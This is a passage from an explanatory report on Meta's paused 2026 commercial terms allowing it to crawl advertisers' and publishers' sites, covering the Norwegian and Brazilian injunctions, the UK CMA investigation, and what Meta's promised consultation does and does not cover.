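| 22 October | The Alliance writes to Zuckerberg, and WAN-IFRA writes to Joel Kaplan, another Meta executive |
| 23 October | Meta moves the start date to 20 November |
| By 27 October | European publishers' organisations write jointly to the European Commission |
| 27 October | Norwegian media companies' court action becomes public |
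| 27 October | Nieman Lab reports a letter to Meta from Senator Adam Schiff |
| 28 October | Stone posts the pledge, and a court in Oslo blocks the terms |
| 30 October | The CMA opens an investigation |
| Late October | Senator Marsha Blackburn writes to Zuckerberg |
| 28 October to 5 November | A Brazilian court issues an injunction |
| 5 November | Meta pauses the terms |

Schiff, a California Democrat, and Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, both asked Zuckerberg to withdraw the terms. Schiff called them "a gross abuse of Meta's power". A senator's letter has no legal force, but Meta needs goodwill in Congress, and criticism from both parties is harder to dismiss as partisan.

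The European Commission did not order Meta to do anything. It told Reuters that it would assess the Movement for an Open Web's complaint under its normal procedures. After the first delay, it welcomed Meta's decision and said it would keep monitoring compliance with EU law. In their joint letter, the European publishers' organisations raised concerns under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest platforms. The Commission also said it had asked some AI companies for overdue summaries of their training data, but Reuters did not report whether Meta was among them.

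In Sweden, the newspaper publishers' association and the journalists' union took the matter to the national competition authority and the government. They wanted a quick answer on whether the terms were compatible with EU and Swedish law.

### The Norwegian injunction

Norwegian publishers went to court instead of waiting for a regulator. Early on 27 October, Tomter and Aasen (2026) reported in *Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten* that the broadcasters NRK and TV 2 and the newspaper group Schibsted were among those suing. MBL, the Norwegian media businesses' association, wrote in its announcement *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026) that the legal action began in the same week as the ruling of 28 October.

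Reports differ on the number of claimants. *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* (Colliander, 2026) gives ten media companies, with MBL coordinating the case, while the Associated Press gives 180. Both are probably right, because a group such as Schibsted owns many newspapers and each can be a separate company. MBL's member newspapers account for about 97 percent of Norwegian newspaper circulation, so nearly the whole industry supported the case.

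Dagens PS's *Norsk domstol stoppar Meta* (2026) reports that the Oslo District Court froze the terms on competition law grounds until it had considered whether they were an abuse of a dominant position. A Norwegian court can grant a preliminary injunction if the claimant shows that it probably has a valid claim and needs protection before trial. On the need for protection, the Oslo court wrote that the media companies risked losing control of editorial content built up over many years. Coffey had similarly warned Zuckerberg of irreversible harm.

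Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, who chairs MBL and whose side won, said the court had agreed that Meta holds a dominant position and that the terms are unreasonable. At this stage a court decides what is probable, and it could reach a different view after a full trial.

ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026) quotes the order's central sentence, which forbids Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, Meta's main European subsidiary, from putting the change to the Commercial Terms into effect until a final ruling on whether it is lawful. The sentence concerns a change of contract, so it does not stop Meta's crawlers from visiting Norwegian websites, and it does not mention the Self-Serve Ad Terms. An injunction between private parties normally protects only those who asked for it, so a US newspaper gains nothing directly from this one. The court ordered Meta to pay 1.2 million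 kroner in legal costs, according to Skipperø's *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta* (2026).

The order has no fixed end date, and Meta's pause did not lift it. There appear to be no reports of an appeal. Norwegian publishers therefore have much firmer protection than Stone offered everyone else, because Meta would be disobeying a court if it revived the same terms against them before a final ruling.

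The order and the pledge came on the same day, but their timing makes it less likely that the order prompted the pledge. Stone's post went up at 16:47 Oslo time, according to the timestamp encoded in its ID number on X. ABC Nyheter published its report on the order at 18:04, and Tameez also places the ruling after the pledge. Meta's lawyers may have received the decision before journalists did, so the order could still have played a part.

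The lawsuit is more likely than the ruling to have prompted Meta's decision. NRK had reported the suit the previous morning, so Meta almost certainly knew about it when Stone posted. A public offer to consult might also have helped Meta argue that the Norwegian companies did not urgently need an injunction. Even after winning, MBL called Meta's assurances insufficient.

### The Brazilian injunction

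Media organisations in Brazil also sued, and Tameez reports that a court there issued a preliminary injunction between the pledge and the pause. She does not name the court or give the legal ground for the order, and its present status is unclear. According to Nieman Lab's headline, the court prohibited Meta from using journalistic content without authorisation. If the headline is accurate, the Brazilian order goes further than the Norwegian one because it restricts Meta's use of articles regardless of its terms, so it would still matter while those terms are paused.

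### The CMA's investigation

On 30 October the CMA (2026) announced an investigation under Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. It said it had heard concerns from the Movement for an Open Web and from the News Media Association, which is a British trade group and not the News/Media Alliance.

UK law suits Coffey's complaint better than US law. Under Chapter II, imposing unfair trading conditions can itself be an abuse, so the CMA does not have to show that the crawl clause strengthened a monopoly or hurt Meta's rivals. Dominance is also easier to prove than monopoly power. UK and EU authorities can presume it from a lasting market share above 50 percent, well below the 75 percent figure Judge Boasberg cited. The CMA still has to define a market and show that Meta dominates it, which Meta will presumably contest.

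The investigation does not yet oblige Meta to change anything. The CMA can impose interim measures to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest, but there is less reason to use them while the terms are on hold. According to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026), the regulator expects to gather information until January 2027. It may then close the case or set out formal objections. If it finds an abuse, it can order Meta to end the abuse and can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

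Meta cannot end the case just by dropping the October revision, because the CMA is also examining the existing terms. The regulator may be looking at the crawling permission in the Self-Serve Ad Terms, which Meta's pause did not affect.

The CMA is relying on an older law because its newer powers over digital companies apply in full only to firms it has designated as having "strategic market status". It has not designated Meta, and its board will next consider candidates in spring 2027. If it designated Meta, it could set rules for the company's conduct without first proving an abuse.

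Meta replied publicly, "We welcome the opportunity to explain our approach" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*). Reuters had suggested that the pledge could stave off regulatory action, but the UK's CMA opened its case two days later.

The CMA is separately asking Meta about Meta One, a new subscription for businesses. The Federation of Small Businesses is worried about what will happen to small firms that post outside links on Facebook and Instagram without subscribing. Local newspapers use their Facebook pages mainly to post such links, so Meta's treatment of non-subscribers could matter to them as much as the crawl clause does. The CMA has not decided whether to take formal action over Meta One.

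### The earlier case on advertisers' data

The CMA has changed Meta's use of businesses' data before. In June 2021 it opened a case, also under Chapter II, about data that Meta collected through its advertising services and its single sign-on, which lets people log in to other companies' sites with a Facebook account. The CMA investigated whether this data gave Meta an unfair advantage over its competitors.

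If a website for second-hand bicycles advertises on Facebook, Meta learns which bicycles people click on and who those people are. Meta could use that information to improve its own Facebook Marketplace, where people also sell second-hand bicycles, at the advertiser's expense. Publishers feared something similar from the crawl clause.

The case ended in November 2023 without a finding that Meta had broken the law. Meta instead offered commitments, which are binding promises a regulator accepts in place of a decision. The CMA's *Investigation into Meta's (formerly Facebook) use of data* records that competitors advertising on Meta's platforms could opt out of having certain data used in Marketplace. Meta also agreed to limit how it uses some advertising data to develop products in the UK. In August 2024 the CMA accepted a change to the commitments that lets Meta exclude certain data from all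 advertisers, so individual competitors need not opt out.

Meta has to ask the CMA before changing these commitments, as it did in 2024, whereas it can change Stone's pledge without outside approval. The CMA also consulted interested parties on the text of the commitments before accepting them. Meta then appointed the accounting firm Grant Thornton, with the CMA's approval, to monitor its compliance, and the firm brought in a technical expert.

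A similar settlement could bar Meta from crawling news sites, or require it to let publishers refuse without losing their business accounts. But the earlier case took 29 months from opening to commitments, and the CMA extended its timetable twice. At that pace, the new investigation would end in March 2029. The 2023 commitments also began with an opt-out, which requires the business to act, whereas Coffey wanted Meta to crawl only the sites of publishers that had opted in. A British settlement would not bind Meta in the United States, though Meta might choose to apply it more widely.

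### How much the letter contributed

The letter probably had little to do with the first delay. The CMA had met Meta on 21 October, the day before Coffey wrote, and described its discussions with the company as urgent. Reuters reported the delay at 15:37 Central European time on 23 October, or 6:37 a.m. at Meta's headquarters in California. Meta would have had roughly one working day to read the letter, decide to postpone two contracts and prepare a statement. It could have done that in an emergency, but Meta was more likely already considering a delay.

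The CMA wrote that Meta announced the delay "following active engagement with the CMA". A regulator has some reason to present events this way, and "following" does not necessarily mean "because of". But the order of events supports the CMA and, unlike the Alliance, it had the power to investigate Meta.

Coffey has a better claim to some credit for the pledge. She had asked Meta to discuss future changes with publishers, and Stone offered to consult industry groups. He attributed the pledge to "publishers' feedback", and the Alliance had sent Meta detailed feedback six days earlier. But WAN-IFRA and the European groups had also given feedback, and Meta was under pressure from regulators and a lawsuit. A company in that position would rather say it had listened to its partners, so Stone's wording is weak evidence of what changed Meta's mind.

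A stronger reason to think that US opposition mattered is that Meta delayed the terms in the United States too, although no US court or regulator had acted against them. Meta can treat countries differently, as it did when it limited some of its 2023 commitments to the UK. If it had been worried only about European regulators, it could have postponed the terms in Europe and introduced them elsewhere. Its decision not to do so suggests that the Alliance, the senators and other American critics had some influence. However, Meta may simply have found one worldwide contract easier to run than several, and expected that starting the terms in one country would prolong the dispute in all of them.

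Meta may also not have badly needed the clause. Alex Springer, technical lead of the SPUR Coalition, a publishers' group, told Digiday that it could be "tone-deaf overreach" by Meta's advertising business rather than a deliberate attempt to take content. If he is right, fairly modest pressure would have been enough to make Meta delay the terms.

By 5 November Meta faced two injunctions and the CMA's investigation, and the letter was two weeks old. The pause also followed from the pledge, because Meta had promised a full consultation only eight days earlier and could hardly expect to finish it by 20 November. The letter therefore contributed to the pause mainly through whatever influence it had on the pledge. If Coffey had not written, Meta would very likely still have missed its October start date, though it might have felt less need to offer American publishers the same delay as European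 ones.

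## What Meta's consultation covers and what the letter asked for

Meta set out its plan in a November post, *Our approach to updating our commercial terms of service* (2026). It would first hold briefings and feedback sessions with publishers and industry groups, then redraft the terms, and then discuss the draft with publishers and regulators in early 2027. It would also provide an explanatory document and give account holders advance notice.

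### What the plan covers

Publishers are better off than in October, when they learned of the terms from Nieman Lab 15 days before the start date. Meta now hears objections before it writes the new draft, when changes are easiest to make. But publishers have no text to respond to yet, so the discussions in early 2027 probably matter more than the feedback sessions. A publisher's lawyer can't check until then whether Meta has removed a phrase such as "associated with your products or services".

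Meta has not given a new start date. If it showed publishers a draft on 1 February, allowed four weeks for comments, and then gave account holders the 30 days' notice that it promises in its general Terms of Service, the new contract would start on 31 March at the earliest. Meta has not committed to either interval.

The consultation covers proposed changes, since Stone's pledge referred to Meta's "proposed ads and business terms update". *Meta halts its Nov 20 terms* (Rijo, 2026) describes the four paused documents as covering every Meta advertiser. Southern reported that the ad terms still in force include a crawling permission, which Meta has not clearly offered to discuss.

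Coffey's request has the same gap, because she asked for talks "around future changes". If Meta rewrote only the Commercial Terms, it could accept everything she wanted in them and still crawl advertisers' sites under the existing ad terms. The CMA's investigation is broader because it also covers Meta's current terms, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*.

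### Who has taken part

Meta describes the participants only by type and does not appear to have named any. Some talks presumably began before it announced the plan, since Meta wrote in the Business Help Center note of 5 November, quoted by Tameez, that it was "continuing to consult with stakeholders".

Neither Meta nor the Alliance appears to have announced a meeting with the other. The Alliance may be taking part in the consultation privately, since it is clearly one of the "industry groups and leaders" Stone promised to consult, and Meta would find it hard to justify leaving out the largest US association of news publishers. But Coffey asked for discussions with the Alliance specifically, and Meta has not publicly agreed to that.

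Businesses outside the news industry have less say. The Commercial Terms bind bakeries and shoe shops too, and the CMA's case concerns thousands of British businesses, according to Rijo. A newspaper association may not speak for publishers like The Steampunk Explorer, whose Stephen Beale drew attention to the crawl clause in October. Under Meta's plan, a business that belongs to no consulted group might learn of the new terms only when Meta notifies account holders, after the discussions are over.

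Publishers also want different things from the talks. News Corp has a paid AI licence, so it will want assurance that new terms do not override that licence. The local newspaper with the school board report has no licence and mainly needs to be able to refuse crawling without losing its Facebook page. If Meta hears mostly from large publishers, it could satisfy them with a sentence about existing agreements that would not help the local paper.

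### The letter's four topics

In the News/Media Alliance's letter, Coffey listed four topics for the talks. The table compares them with Meta's public statements, contracts and technical documentation.

| Topic in the letter | What Meta has said | What Meta has put in writing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which products and uses Meta wants the content for | The crawling terms applied only to ads and business products and were not about scraping news sites | The draft of 16 October limited use to "advertising and business products", but Meta has since taken it down | A list of products, and a statement on whether they include generative AI |
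| How publishers can opt in to scraping, separately from access to business products | Publishers can block its crawlers | The Commercial Terms in force tell businesses that reject an update to stop all business use | A way to refuse crawling and keep the account |
| Which crawlers and other bots Meta will use | It has not changed how it uses crawlers | Its documentation names five crawlers and their purposes | A complete list, a promise to use no others, and rules for contractors |
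| How Meta will respect robots.txt, registration walls and paywalls | Its crawlers follow robots.txt; it declined to say whether test credentials would be used on paywalls | Its documentation says a disallow rule blocks the named crawlers, with exceptions for two | A commitment in the contract, and any rule on logins |

Meta is furthest from the letter on opting in. Meta's present system allows it to crawl publishers that do nothing, while Coffey's would require them to opt in first. If only one publisher in five changed its setting, whatever the default, Meta could crawl the other four under an opt-out system but none of them under an opt-in system. The default could therefore matter more than the wording of the permission.

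Meta has a reasonable objection to requiring every site to opt in. If it wants current prices from millions of shops, many shopkeepers who would welcome the visits will never opt in. Meta could instead include shops by default and ask news sites first. It would then have to decide which sites are news sites, but it could hardly argue that it can't, since it did so when it blocked news outlets across Canada in 2023. Some of its choices there were no doubt contested.

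It should be easier to settle which crawlers Meta uses, because Meta already publishes most of this information. In the contract, Meta could refer to its published list of crawlers and promise to announce additions before using them. It would lose some freedom to experiment and have to control its contractors more closely.

Meta's general statement about robots.txt is too broad, since Meta-ExternalFetcher may bypass the file. Meta also words the file's instructions as requests, telling site owners that they can specify how they "would prefer" its crawlers to behave. Meta supports robots.txt "rather than non-standard formats like NoAI tags", which site owners add to a page's code to ask companies not to use the page for AI. A publisher that relied on such a tag would get no protection from Meta's promise, even if Meta kept it.

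Meta could cover most of this topic by agreeing in the contract not to collect pages that a site's robots.txt file forbids and not to create accounts to reach pages behind a login. The first commitment would need an exception, if publishers accepted it, for links that a user asks Meta AI to open. Meta has given no public reason for refusing either commitment.

None of Coffey's four topics concerns payment, though she complained about it elsewhere in the letter, so Meta could satisfy all four without paying anyone. One likely reason she left it out is the antitrust risk of bargaining jointly over what Meta should pay. Another may be that a working opt-in would let each publisher name its own price before agreeing.

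### What the Norwegian publishers and WAN-IFRA want

Norwegian publishers' demands include payment. Randi S. Øgrey, chief executive of their association MBL, said in an Associated Press story that Meta should commit in the new terms to respecting publishers' reservations against scraping, use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement, and not marginalise publishers on its platforms for refusing the terms.

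In EU copyright law, a "reservation" is an owner's refusal to let others mine published work with computers. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, owners can state one in places such as a site's metadata or terms and conditions, as long as it is machine-readable. If Øgrey meant the word in that sense, her demand is broader than a promise to obey robots.txt.

The demand for separate agreements has precedent, since Meta already signs them with large publishers such as Condé Nast. Øgrey is in effect asking Meta to treat every publisher's journalism as it treats Condé Nast's, though Meta may have no interest in buying a small Norwegian paper's work.

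Her last demand covers reduced reach for publishers that refuse, which Coffey's list omits. Coffey wanted the opt-in kept separate from "obtaining access" to business products, but Meta could grant that and still show a refusing publisher's posts to fewer people. Diario de Navarra's *Los editores de noticias exigen a Meta retirar sus planes* (2026) reports that news publishers, in a letter to Zuckerberg, asked that refusing bring no penalty in access, distribution or traffic, which covers this case.

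A rule against such penalties would be hard to enforce. If Facebook traffic to publishers that refuse crawling fell by 20 percent in six months, the cause might be a penalty, or Facebook might be showing less news to everyone. An investigator would need to compare these publishers with similar ones that allowed crawling. There would be little sign of a penalty if the second group's traffic fell by 18 percent, but a fall of only 2 percent would point to a possible penalty. Only Meta has the data for a proper comparison, so publishers would need an independent monitor like the one that checks Meta's 2023 commitments to the CMA.

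WAN-IFRA sent Zuckerberg an open letter on 29 October, the day after the pledge. *News Publishers Demand Meta Stop Using Their Content Without Permission* (Katz, 2026) reports that WAN-IFRA wants publishers to be able to block Meta from collecting their content without losing Facebook and Instagram. The group also wants enforceable safeguards instead of assurances that Meta will consider its concerns.

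A right to block is weaker than the Alliance's opt-in, because it protects only the publishers who use it. Meta could tell WAN-IFRA that robots.txt already gives publishers that right, and would be partly correct. The dispute would then be about enforcement, and about crawlers that may ignore the file or that publishers would lose too much by blocking. Meta might well prefer a right to block, since it could keep crawling every site whose owner had not objected. If the publishers' groups disagree on whether to ask for opt-in or opt-out, Meta can choose the one it prefers and still say it listened to the industry.

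### Consultation, negotiation and commitment

Stone promised a consultation, in which one side asks for views and then makes the decision itself. In a negotiation, nothing takes effect until both sides agree. Either can lead to a binding commitment, which restricts what a company can do after the talks end. The value of Stone's consultation depends on who decides, whether people who aren't taking part can see the drafts and responses, and whether objections can change the result.

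Meta will write the new draft and decide when to end the consultation. ConductAtlas recorded a rule that anyone who objects to the terms must stop all business use. Unless Meta also drops that rule, a publisher that attends every feedback session and still dislikes the final terms will have to accept them or stop all business use, the same choice as in October.

Australia took a different approach, and the ACCC's *Mandatory news media bargaining code* (2020) was an early step. The government had told the ACCC, the country's competition regulator, to write a code that would correct the imbalance of bargaining power between news businesses and platforms, and to publish a draft for comment. The people consulted did not make the decision there either, but a public body did, and the purpose was to give publishers a real negotiation. Under the law that followed, if a platform covered by the code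 cannot agree on payment with a publisher, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer, so the platform cannot just end the talks and impose its own terms.

Meta's own history is the fairer comparison on openness. Adweek's *Facebook modifies proposed changes to terms of service, provides explanations* describes a system introduced in 2009, in which Facebook showed users proposed changes, took comments and questions, and sometimes held a vote. In the case Adweek reported, Facebook then released a revised proposal and explained the revisions in more detail. The comment period could be short, but anyone with an account could read the proposals and respond. Egan's *Updating our Terms and Policies* (2014) gave users seven days to comment on new versions of three documents.

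Meta's 2026 plan allows more time, and Meta says it will redraft the terms after hearing from publishers, but the plan appears less open in other respects. Meta has committed to discussing the new draft with publishers and regulators, but apparently not to publishing the draft for general comment or releasing what participants tell it. The explanatory document could partly make up for this if it lists the main objections and Meta's reasons for rejecting any of them. If it only explains what the final terms mean, it will resemble the explanations Meta offered in October.

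Meta could publish the draft and still keep its talks with publishers private. In private, a publisher may speak more freely about its licences or technical defences because competitors cannot read its comments, and Meta may admit to uncertainty that it would not put in a public document.

Objections can evidently lead Meta to change its wording. It removed "train" within a day of Nieman Lab's first report and has since put four documents on hold. But it did so after public criticism of a published text, and it may find private comments on an unpublished draft easier to set aside. Meta has also not announced another round of redrafting after the discussions in early 2027, so publishers do not know whether objections at that point would lead to new wording or only to a better explanation of the existing wording.

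Facebook's past user votes invited objections but gave them little force. In December 2012, nearly nine in ten of about 670,000 voters opposed a set of changes that included ending such votes. The result would have bound Facebook only if 30 percent of its users, roughly 300 million people, had voted, and the company went ahead with the changes. Meta's new plan includes no vote and sets no level of publisher opposition that would block it.

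Some publishers have leverage over Meta beyond a right to be heard. Meta cannot impose October's change on the Norwegian companies that won the injunction until a court issues a final ruling, so it has a reason to bargain with them. Publishers with material that Meta wants for its AI products can withhold a licence. Local newspapers have neither advantage, and depend on Meta's willingness to listen or on what others obtain for them.

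Coffey asked Meta to put its commitments into the terms "as an outcome of these discussions". This would help publishers, because they could then sue over a broken promise rather than only point to a spokesman's post on X. But Meta can change the terms. If it promised in April 2027 to obey robots.txt and removed that promise in an update a year later, a publisher that kept using Facebook after the notice would, on Meta's reading, have accepted the removal. To prevent this, the contract would need to require each publisher's express agreement before Meta could change the crawling rules, which Coffey did not ask for.

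Commitments to a regulator would be more durable, at least in the United Kingdom, because Meta would need the CMA's approval to change them. The CMA has said it is concerned about Meta "requiring" publishers to accept the terms, so Meta would have difficulty satisfying it just by narrowing the list of uses if publishers still had to accept crawling to keep their accounts. Coffey's second topic concerns the same requirement, so the British case could indirectly help the Alliance's members if Meta used the same contract in both countries.

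### Reactions and events to early December

Most known reactions from publishers' groups date from the days around the pledge, about three weeks before reports of the plan appeared. About five hours after Stone's post, the AAP published its demand that Meta drop the terms. It may have prepared the statement earlier, but it evidently did not see an offer to consult as a reason to withhold it.

The Movement for an Open Web was more pleased, calling Meta's postponement and the CMA's investigation a "significant win" but warning that this was only the start, according to the Associated Press. Its co-founder Tim Cowen wanted regulators to say quickly and clearly that such terms were unacceptable. Waiting for Meta's feedback sessions to finish would delay such a statement.

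As of early December, Meta does not appear to have published a new draft or set a date for one. The CMA expects to gather information until January 2027, shortly before or during the period when Meta plans to show regulators its revised terms. British officials may therefore have the draft while they decide whether to take the case further, and Meta will have good reason to write it with them in mind.
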